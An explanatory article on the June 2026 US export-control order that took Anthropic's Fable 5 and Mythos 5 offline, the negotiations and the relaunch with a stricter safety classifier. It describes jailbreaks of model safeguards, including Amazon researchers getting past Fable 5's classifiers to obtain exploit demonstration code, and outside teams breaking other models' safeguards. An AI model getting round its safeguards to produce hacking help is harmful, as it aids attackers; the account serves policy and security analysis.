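# Government orders to withdraw or change frontier AI models, and how they affect release decisions

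## How a government can reach an AI model that is already in use

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. For most of the technology's history, these companies largely decided for themselves when to release a model, to whom and with what limits. In 2026 the US government began to intervene in those decisions, sometimes by formal order and sometimes by request. European Union law lets regulators have a model withdrawn, and a few countries had already blocked chatbots until the developers changed them. How much a government can achieve in any of these ways depends first on where the model runs.

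### Hosted and open-weight models

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. Training adjusts these numbers. Anyone who has the file and enough specialised chips can run the model. Most of the leading US developers keep the file to themselves and offer a hosted model, which runs on their own servers or a cloud company's. Customers send requests to the server and receive answers from it.

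People can reach a single hosted model by many routes. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, people could type to it in the Claude.ai app. Programmers could use it in a coding tool, Claude Code, or build their own products on it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Cloud companies also resold access, and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered the model the same day (AWS, 2026). Companies such as Vercel run gateways that pass requests from their customers' software to many developers' models. All these routes end at servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and no customer has a copy of the model to use if those servers stop offering it.

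A government order can lead to a shutdown within hours. On June 12, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. His *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records a reply just before 9:58 pm and an error message at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. Vercel's customers also lost access to the model, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*.

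The shutdown was fast but broader than the order required. The order covered only foreign nationals, but everyone lost access, including Americans, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A developer can cut off one group of users only if it has already built a way to identify them.

Anyone can download an open-weight model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organisation Concordia AI with the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls such releases one-directional because a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. Many standard safety procedures assume that the developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release, and it loses all three abilities when it publishes the weights. A host can install a fix for every user at once, but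 a corrected open-weight model helps only the people who switch to it.

The law can still reach open-weight models to some extent. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Hosting looks like one candidate. The largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run, as Tse and colleagues point out, so many users will rent access from a company that runs the model for them, and a government can order that company to stop. It can't do the same to someone abroad who has their own chips. An article in Tech Policy Press responds to the common objection that a US ban would bind only law-abiding Americans, since published weights spread around the world in minutes. It replies that opponents of gun control say the same about guns, and that safety reviews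 have no force unless a model that fails can be banned. That is a reasonable case for having a law, but a ban can still only reduce the use of a published model, not end it.

The difference matters more as open-weight models catch up. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by six months to a year. On hacking tasks, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that two leading Chinese models performed like US models released four to seven months earlier. If those figures hold, taking a hosted model offline gives a government some months before a comparable model is available that no one can withdraw. It may also push customers toward open-weight models in the meantime. *Model Panic*, an opinion piece from the R Street Institute,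 argues that the June shutdown helped Chinese open-weight developers.

### The path to release

A government can step in at several points, because a release is a long process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, divides the work into six stages:

1. Developers collect and clean the training data.
2. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, they produce a base model with broad knowledge.
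3. In post-training they refine the base model for its intended uses, alternating between more training and more tests until the results meet their specification.
4. They join the model to other components, such as a chat interface and content filters, to make a usable product.
5. They deploy the product, inside the company or to customers.
6. They monitor how people use it and keep updating it.

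For the most capable models, testing and safeguards now take up much of the time just before launch. Fable 5 is a well-documented example. Anthropic tested what the model could do and how it behaved, and published the results in a long technical document called a system card. It also paid outsiders to attack the safeguards, a practice called red-teaming. Participants in a bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way past the safeguards, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. US officials also took part in the testing. Anthropic then launched the model with deliberately strict safeguards and said it would loosen them later.

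Government testing of this kind was voluntary in the United States when *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) described it in May. The leading companies were already giving their models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models.

Launch is less final for a hosted AI model than for a car or a drug, because the developer can still change the filters, the list of users or the model itself afterwards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. The public got it as Fable 5, with full safeguards, and a small group of vetted security teams got it as Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted.

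### Safety classifiers and jailbreaks

Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests. Since that training sometimes fails, they add safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones they classify as dangerous. When a classifier blocked a request to Fable 5, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user got a notice saying so.

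Deciding what to block is difficult because finding a flaw in a program is the first step towards both repairing it and breaking in. An engineer and a criminal may therefore type the same request. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) places requests on a scale from benign through ambiguous to harmful. The classifiers block harmful and ambiguous requests, plus some that are probably innocent. The company calls this last group a safety margin. A wider margin stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

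A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, for instance by rewording a forbidden request or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock:

- A minor jailbreak gets the user into the safety margin, where the answers are very unlikely to do harm.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

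Anthropic also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks. The company has an interest in saying this, but the evidence mostly supports it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attacks have become harder but that users still sometimes succeed with simple rewording. If Anthropic is right, the existence of a jailbreak is a poor test for taking a model offline, because nearly every model will have one. A usable test has to consider how much the jailbreak lets users do and whether weaker models already let them do the same.

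Classifiers can also allow a host to change a model within weeks of a government's request. They are separate from the main model, so the host can retrain or tighten them without repeating months of pre-training. The developer of an open-weight model has no equivalent, since whoever runs the downloaded file can leave the classifiers off.

### Five kinds of intervention

| Intervention | What the government does | Example |
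|---|---|---|
| Ordered withdrawal | Issues an order that ends customers' access to a model already on offer | The order of June 12, 2026 led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone |
| Restriction of who may use the model | Lets some users in and keeps others out | On June 26 the US government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations while other customers waited |
| Compelled modification | Orders a change to the model, its safeguards or its terms of use, or makes the change the price of access to a market | Anthropic built a stricter classifier, working with the government, during the weeks the June order was in force |
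| Delay before release | Holds up a launch while officials examine the model | A US review framework set up in 2026 gives officials access to a model before its launch |
| Informal request backed by a threat | Asks, with no order, when the developer has reason to fear one | In spring 2026 AI companies cooperated with White House plans for vetting models to avoid harsher measures |

Real cases tend to mix these methods. According to an Axios account relayed by 9to5Mac, the June case began when the administration tried and failed to talk Anthropic out of the release. An order followed, then access for a selected few, then general access with a new classifier in place. It is debatable whether the government compelled Anthropic to add the classifier. Anthropic presents it as its own prompt response to a reported weakness, but the company was building it while the government kept the model off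 the market, and that probably had some influence.

Informal pressure is the hardest kind to document, because it leaves no order for a court to review and a company that gives way can describe its choice as voluntary. The companies' motives in spring 2026 are known only from what unnamed sources told reporters in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Ball and Frazier recommend that companies adopt a voluntary testing period of two or three weeks before launch, partly because they say it would avert a mandatory one. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the administration's unpublished US review framework as de facto licensing, meaning that developers need approval in practice although no law requires it.

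### Why the question became urgent in April 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to sell to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Many were zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's developers. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human steering and also worked out how to exploit many of them.

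Outside tests supported the developer's claims about its model, though some people dismissed the announcement as publicity. The UK AI Security Institute had the model attempt a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which Ball and Frazier say would take a human about 20 hours. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's previous best model. The test networks had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a company with a security team watching.

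Anthropic responded with a staged release. It would offer the model to a small approved group first, and release models of that class to everyone only once the safeguards were good enough. Through Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the work. In *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, Carvão (2026) called this a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models.

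The Glasswing announcement also changed the politics of AI regulation. President Trump had revoked the previous administration's AI order on his first day back in office and had spent a year removing federal safety measures. Within a month of the announcement, the White House was considering a formal role for government in vetting new models before release, Axios reported. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's abilities, so one company could no longer limit access to those abilities by withholding its own model.

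It was much less clear that the government had the power to do this. In early May, Ball and Frazier reviewed the most likely statutes. The strongest candidate was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president direct private industry to meet defence needs, but they doubted that it allowed compulsory testing of AI models. They thought two others, on emergency economic powers and on communications, were even less likely to hold up in court. Their shortlist did not include export control law, which the Commerce Department used less than six weeks later to stop a model that was already on sale.

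The first thing to establish about any intervention is therefore what legal power the government used, if any. The second is what the developer changed, whether the model, its safeguards or its list of users. The third, and the hardest to answer from public evidence, is how the intervention affected later releases by the developer and its competitors.

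## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The Commerce Department's letter of June 12 reached Anthropic three days after Fable 5 went on sale. In *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Stan (2026) described the shutdown that followed as apparently the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline. The press has since published the letter. Officials and Anthropic disagree about what they told each other in the hours before the letter, and therefore about whether the order was a last resort or close to a first response.

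### The launch and the worries before it

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differed only in their safeguards, which in Fable 5 covered hacking, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. At launch Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to organisations that already had Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from the hacking ability Mythos had shown in Anthropic's tests, where it wrote working attack code for a publicly known flaw in the core of Windows in 31 minutes.

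Officials were already uneasy about who had access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post account of how trust broke down. Anthropic had sent the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that it wanted to give access, and the administration approved the list. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China.

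Anthropic cut off a global telecoms company when the government asked. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House said it had threatened export controls over the matter, but a source close to Anthropic said the company had acted without any such threat. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence agency, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. If so, some officials wanted export controls before Amazon gave them a reason to impose them.

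### How Amazon's report reached the government

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company, and it resells Anthropic's models through its cloud business. In the days after the launch, Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 and found a way past the safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them, as Anthropic later confirmed.

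Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and has designed vulnerability programmes for Microsoft and the Pentagon, read the report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the test code contained flaws that were already public and flaws the researchers had planted. The test therefore showed that users could get past a safeguard, but it didn't show them using Fable 5 to discover anything new or dangerous.

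Amazon told Anthropic about the finding promptly. The government learned of it almost by accident, if Herrera and Nolan's sources are right. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day, and added that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him, including those from other companies.

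*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a different account from Politico, in which the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials then decided to act and President Trump signed off, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

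### What the letter required

Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on Friday. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, uses these letters to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for a specified export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking.

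News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) describes a copy of the letter, which required Anthropic to obtain an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model until further notice. The rule also covered deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats such a release as an export to that person's country. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company failed to comply.

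Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any organisation incorporated elsewhere. The rule made no exception for allies, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, many of whom needed the models for their work.

The risk Lutnick named was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. But he gave no facts to support this, and it's hard to see why a worry about military intelligence users in some countries called for a rule against all foreigners. Whether export law reaches this far is a separate and difficult legal question.

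### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans too

Anthropic could not obey the letter by blocking connections from abroad, because it also covered foreign nationals in the United States. An internet address or a credit card may indicate where a customer is, but not their citizenship. Business customers were even harder to check, because a US company with a single account might have foreign staff, or might have built Fable 5 into a product for users whom Anthropic never dealt with. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality. Few companies could set up such checks in an evening, and any mistake might have been a crime.

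Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials meant all along to stop everyone from using Fable 5, and chose export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only by switching it off. The best evidence is that, before the letter, the government wanted Anthropic to take the model away from all its users unless it could fix the problem, which both sides agree on. An official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Export law gives no obvious way to keep an American from using an American product, so a rule about foreigners may have been the closest available option. This account of the government's intent seems to me unproven, but it fits the sequence of events better than a narrow concern about foreign users does.

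### Two accounts of the same Friday

David Sacks gave the administration's account in a post on X on Saturday, June 13. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had stepped down as the White House's AI chief in March but still advised the president. Anthropic had published its statement the night before, and people close to both sides filled in details for reporters.

| Point | The administration's account | Anthropic's account |
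|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | Anthropic failed to honour a June 2 executive order on AI and cybersecurity | The government helped test Fable 5 and explicitly approved its release |
| The first request | Officials spent hours on Friday asking the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model | Officials called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down |
| The reason officials gave | A trusted partner of both sides had got past Fable 5's safeguards | The caller cited a national security threat and gave no details |
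| The reply | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, played down the risk and refused | The company asked what the threat was so that it could fix it |
| How serious the bypass was | It unlocked dangerous hacking abilities | It was narrow and exposed a few minor, known flaws that other models could also find |

Some of this is now established. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter. Amazon found a bypass, Anthropic took the models down only after it had the letter, and Amodei argued to officials that the bypass was minor. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the order had not gone through a review by other agencies and had not needed one, according to S&P Global (2026).

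The accounts of how much notice Anthropic got can mostly be reconciled. Anthropic may have had a 90-minute deadline, and officials may also have spent hours trying to persuade it. If the call came at 1 pm, the deadline passed at 2:30, and the letter arrived almost three hours later. Amodei and his colleagues were talking to officials for part of the afternoon. According to Politico, Bessent told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision. However, an official told Axios that the talks took place early on Friday, which would put them before the call that Anthropic described as the first.

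Sacks's claim that Amodei refused to fix the flaw is harder to judge. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic's initial position was that this was "not a real issue", while a source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve anything. Both could be describing the same conversation, in which Anthropic questioned the finding and officials took that as a refusal. The blogger thezvi reads the evidence this way in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, suggesting that the "lack of seriousness" officials complained of may have amounted to asking for details on a Friday afternoon. A fix was possible, since Anthropic trained a stricter classifier over the following weeks, but it could hardly have done so in 90 minutes. It could have paused the model while it investigated, which a source familiar with the government's thinking said would have prevented the order.

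By Friday evening, Anthropic knew roughly what the dispute was about, although it complained that it had no details. It said in its statement that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, but also that it had reviewed a report it believed was behind the order. It may have known before then, because Amazon had already reported the bypass to it.

The claim of explicit approval is also uncertain. On June 13 a source close to the company told Axios only that it had notified the government several times about the launch and that the government had not objected. Anthropic later described this as explicit approval, which is a stronger claim. But it's also unclear how Anthropic could have followed the executive order. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the order called for a voluntary testing process, which the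 government had not yet had time to build when Lutnick sent his letter.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick about these gaps on June 18. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked when officials first raised concerns with Anthropic and through what channel, whether officials requested a voluntary pause, and whether officials gave the company the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They asked for answers by June 26.

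### What standard the government applied

Anthropic's main objection was that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, every leading developer would essentially have to stop launching new models, because none of them can prevent all jailbreaks. The company added that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a clear process set out in law.

Officials answered this anonymously, telling Axios that other models on the market were not comparable threats because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. They said any future model at that level would have to go through the government first. On that view, the test was whether a bypass gave access to an unusually dangerous model. That test would stop far fewer launches than the one Anthropic criticized, at least until its rivals' models reached that level.

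Anthropic judged the bypass by what Amazon's researchers had got out of Fable 5, which was routine security work, while officials judged it by what was behind the safeguard, which Anthropic itself had described as too dangerous for general release. Amazon's report wasn't enough to show whether this small hole in the safeguard was a sign of larger ones. Testing could have shown that, but the government carried out more tests of the safeguards only after it had issued the order. I think Anthropic has the stronger argument about this particular bypass, but that doesn't mean a developer's own judgement should decide the matter next time, a point that thezvi also makes.

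### Whether the government singled Anthropic out

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that some people saw the order as further punishment of Anthropic. The company had refused contract terms that the Pentagon wanted, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. That dispute was still in the courts in June. Sacks had also publicly called the company "woke" and accused it of using fear to win favourable regulation. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, said he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

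Several facts fit the suspicion. The letter named only Anthropic, although Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about every leading model. Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale, could do what Amazon's report described. One official told Axios, "They screwed us," and others were annoyed that Anthropic had turned to a security expert whom they considered a radical Democrat. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude might be enough to settle the matter. If so, the government was not judging the model on technical grounds alone.

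There is also a fair amount of evidence against a simple grudge:

- The warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered, and other companies called too.
- Security officials had worried about Mythos for weeks, partly because of the telecoms company. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported a further suspicion that a China-linked group had got into Mythos, though Anthropic said the White House never raised this in the talks about the jailbreak.
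- The White House had been repairing relations with Anthropic since the Pentagon dispute, and it let Fable 5 launch.
- Sacks and a White House official both denied any link to that dispute.
- Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its own next model.

The denials are weak evidence, since officials would have made them either way. The request to OpenAI is stronger evidence because it shows that the government was willing to slow a company it got on with. But that request came before the launch and did not shut down a product already in use. I suspect that the security concern was real and that the bad relationship made officials quicker to issue the order and less willing to listen to Anthropic. Critics such as Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, would add that Anthropic was partly responsible, because it had spent two months publicly warning how dangerous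 Mythos was and the government believed it.

### Who lost access, and what it cost them

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Its other models stayed online, so most of those people could still use Opus 4.8. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic had included Fable 5 in its Pro, Max and Team plans at no extra charge for 14 days, until June 22. Subscribers got fewer than four of those days. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a business customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23 to overturn the order.

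Cloud companies also lost a product. Amazon confirmed that the shutdown affected its cloud business, and Anthropic later had to restore access through Google and Microsoft too. An Amazon engineer told Fortune that some employees joked that their company had "snitched". Others were sorry they had never had a chance to try Fable 5.

Security teams had more at stake because the order took Mythos 5 from Project Glasswing, which had grown to about 200 organisations. On Sunday, June 14, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director to lift the controls. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reported 126 signatures within days, including at least 26 current or former security chiefs and 21 chief executives. The signatories argued that the bypass allowed only secure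 code review, which defenders routinely do, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

Moussouris, who signed the letter, argued more specifically that no developer could remove the behaviour in Amazon's report without making its model worse at defensive work, because defenders need a model to find a flaw, repair it and test the repair. She had seen export controls go wrong before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries, added controls on "intrusion software" that were worded so broadly that they also covered sharing information about flaws. She was one of the experts who spent years negotiating exemptions. Her view deserves weight because she had read Amazon's report and sat on a Commerce Department advisory committee, though Anthropic chose to show her the report.

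The open letter describes Mythos-class models as "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but also argues that defenders urgently need them back. These claims weaken each other, because defenders lost little if other models can do the same work, and the government had more reason to worry if they can't. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said the letter's statements contradicted each other and noted that most defenders had never had Mythos. The signatories could reply that many models could do the task in Amazon's report, while Mythos was still the best tool for larger jobs. That is plausible, but it is an argument about likely harm, not evidence of how many flaws went unrepaired in June.

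For Anthropic's rivals, the shutdown removed a strong competitor but created a risk they shared. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) noted that both Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations depended on selling their best models worldwide. Jim Reid, a Deutsche Bank analyst, wrote that anything more than a temporary restriction would be bad news for US technology companies. Anthropic was especially exposed because investors had just valued it at $965 billion and it had filed confidentially to list its shares that same month.

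Allied governments found that their access to the models depended on a decision in Washington. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss hurt their cyber capabilities. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Nolan describes renewed calls for "sovereign AI", meaning models, data and computing power under a country's own control. These were mostly political statements, and Europe could not have built a replacement for Fable 5 in two weeks. But supporters of sovereign AI could now cite a real case instead of a hypothetical one.

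### Two weeks of talks

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. Officials told Axios that three of them, Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini, would meet the Commerce Department the next day, and that more meetings were planned at the CIA and with the White House science adviser. By Tuesday the talks had ended without a deal. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that no one could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can build.

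The government seems to have softened its demand within days. On June 18 Politico reported that the two sides were working on an agreement to restore both models and develop a shared way to judge when a jailbreak is dangerous. Anthropic also changed its negotiators. Tom Brown, one of its founders, met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei took a hands-off role to reduce friction, according to people familiar with the talks cited in a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2026). Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns. On June 25, the thirteenth full day of the shutdown, both models were still offline.

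## The changes that brought the two models back

The June 12 letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner used Fable 5 or Mythos 5, but it did not require changes to either model. A company would normally respond by applying for a licence. Here, the Commerce Department first exempted a list of users and then dropped the requirement altogether. Meanwhile, Anthropic tightened Fable 5's safeguards and promised the government more access to its future models. No published document describes this as an exchange, but officials had told Anthropic that they would lift the controls once it dealt with their security concerns. In practice, then, Anthropic had to change the product before it could sell it again.

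### Mythos 5 returned first

On Friday, June 26, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, the Anthropic founder who had taken over the talks, that he had decided "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that there were more than 100 partners, all US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. An annex to the letter named the partners. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic.

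This removed the practical problem that had forced the shutdown. Anthropic no longer had to determine each user's nationality, only whether the customer was on the list. A French engineer, for example, could use Mythos 5 as long as their company was listed.

Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to Axios. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5.

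Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5 even though it has fewer safeguards, probably because the government could limit its risk by choosing who used it. Fable 5 was a product for the general public, so the only way to limit its risk was to change what the model would do for any user. A stricter filter on Fable 5 therefore can't explain why Mythos 5 returned.

On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls on both models. He cited the Bureau of Industry and Security's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not say what had changed to reduce those risks. In a post on X, he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although no US law required developers to have their models approved.

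Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on Wednesday, July 1. Subscribers on most paid plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it until July 7, after which they had to buy credits. Mythos 5 remained available only to the approved US organisations. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model back to its other partners at home and abroad, but said it was still coordinating with the government about doing so.

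Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described the withdrawal as a major change after "recurring flip-flopping". The withdrawal gave Anthropic little lasting protection, because the department can send another such letter whenever it sees a reason.

### What the new classifier blocks

Anthropic trained the new safety classifier during the shutdown, working with the government. The classifier targets the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Requests it flags go to Opus 4.8, as blocked requests had done since launch.

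According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. That rate covers only this technique, and a variation on it might get through more often. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The real odds are probably lower, because the failure rate is below 1% and Anthropic also searches past use for patterns of misuse.

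Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the Commerce Department's own standards agency, published the proof in June. In mid-June officials had reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, so they had accepted considerably less by the end of the month.

The change had a drawback for people doing ordinary programming. Anthropic said that more routine coding and debugging would fall back to Opus 4.8 in the near term, but it gave no figure for the increase. The Hacker News (2026) reported that even before the change, the filters had stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks in one of Anthropic's tests. That test did not include attempts to evade the filters, which is how Amazon's researchers got their results.

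By Anthropic's own rules, a blocked debugging request is a mistake. In a follow-up post, Anthropic sorted security work into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power plant, help attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of them.
- High-risk dual uses, such as breaking into a client's network to test it, are normal work for professionals but look the same as an attack. The classifiers should block these too, until Anthropic has better ways to identify trustworthy users.
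- Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction to be safe.
- Benign uses include debugging, secure coding and repairing known flaws, and the classifiers should let them through.

The boundaries are hard to draw in practice. The Resilient Cyber article gives a first-hand example, in which a classifier interrupted a Fable 5 search for recent research on jailbreaks and switched the user to Opus 4.8.

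### Who tested the models and the safeguards

Anthropic's case that the original bypass was minor rests largely on its own tests. It checked whether other models could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and several could, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic then tried the single exploit demonstration on eight models, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could reproduce what Fable 5 had done.

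These results are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. They don't show what Fable 5 could have done against harder targets if someone had used the same technique. Anthropic said the technique exposed no hacking ability unique to Mythos-class models, but the company was assessing its own product during a dispute over whether it could sell that product.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, examined both the old safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The Resilient Cyber article says CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic did not claim this.

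If Anthropic reported CAISI's view accurately, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards in place when Lutnick ordered the controls, which is awkward for the government. Officials could answer that strong safeguards may still be too weak for a model this dangerous, or that the tests came too late to inform the order. Neither answer explains why adding one classifier was enough to get the controls lifted.

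Four weeks after the relaunch, FAR.AI, an outside safety research organisation, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while it broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

### What Anthropic promised the government

When it announced the relaunch, Anthropic published four commitments, some of which extended work it was already doing:

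1. It will give government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. They can test both the model and its safeguards before a broad release, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside them.
2. It will investigate serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly and notify officials. It will also share new safeguards for independent testing and give officials its reports on attackers before it publishes them.
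3. It will set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
4. It will work with officials and competitors towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

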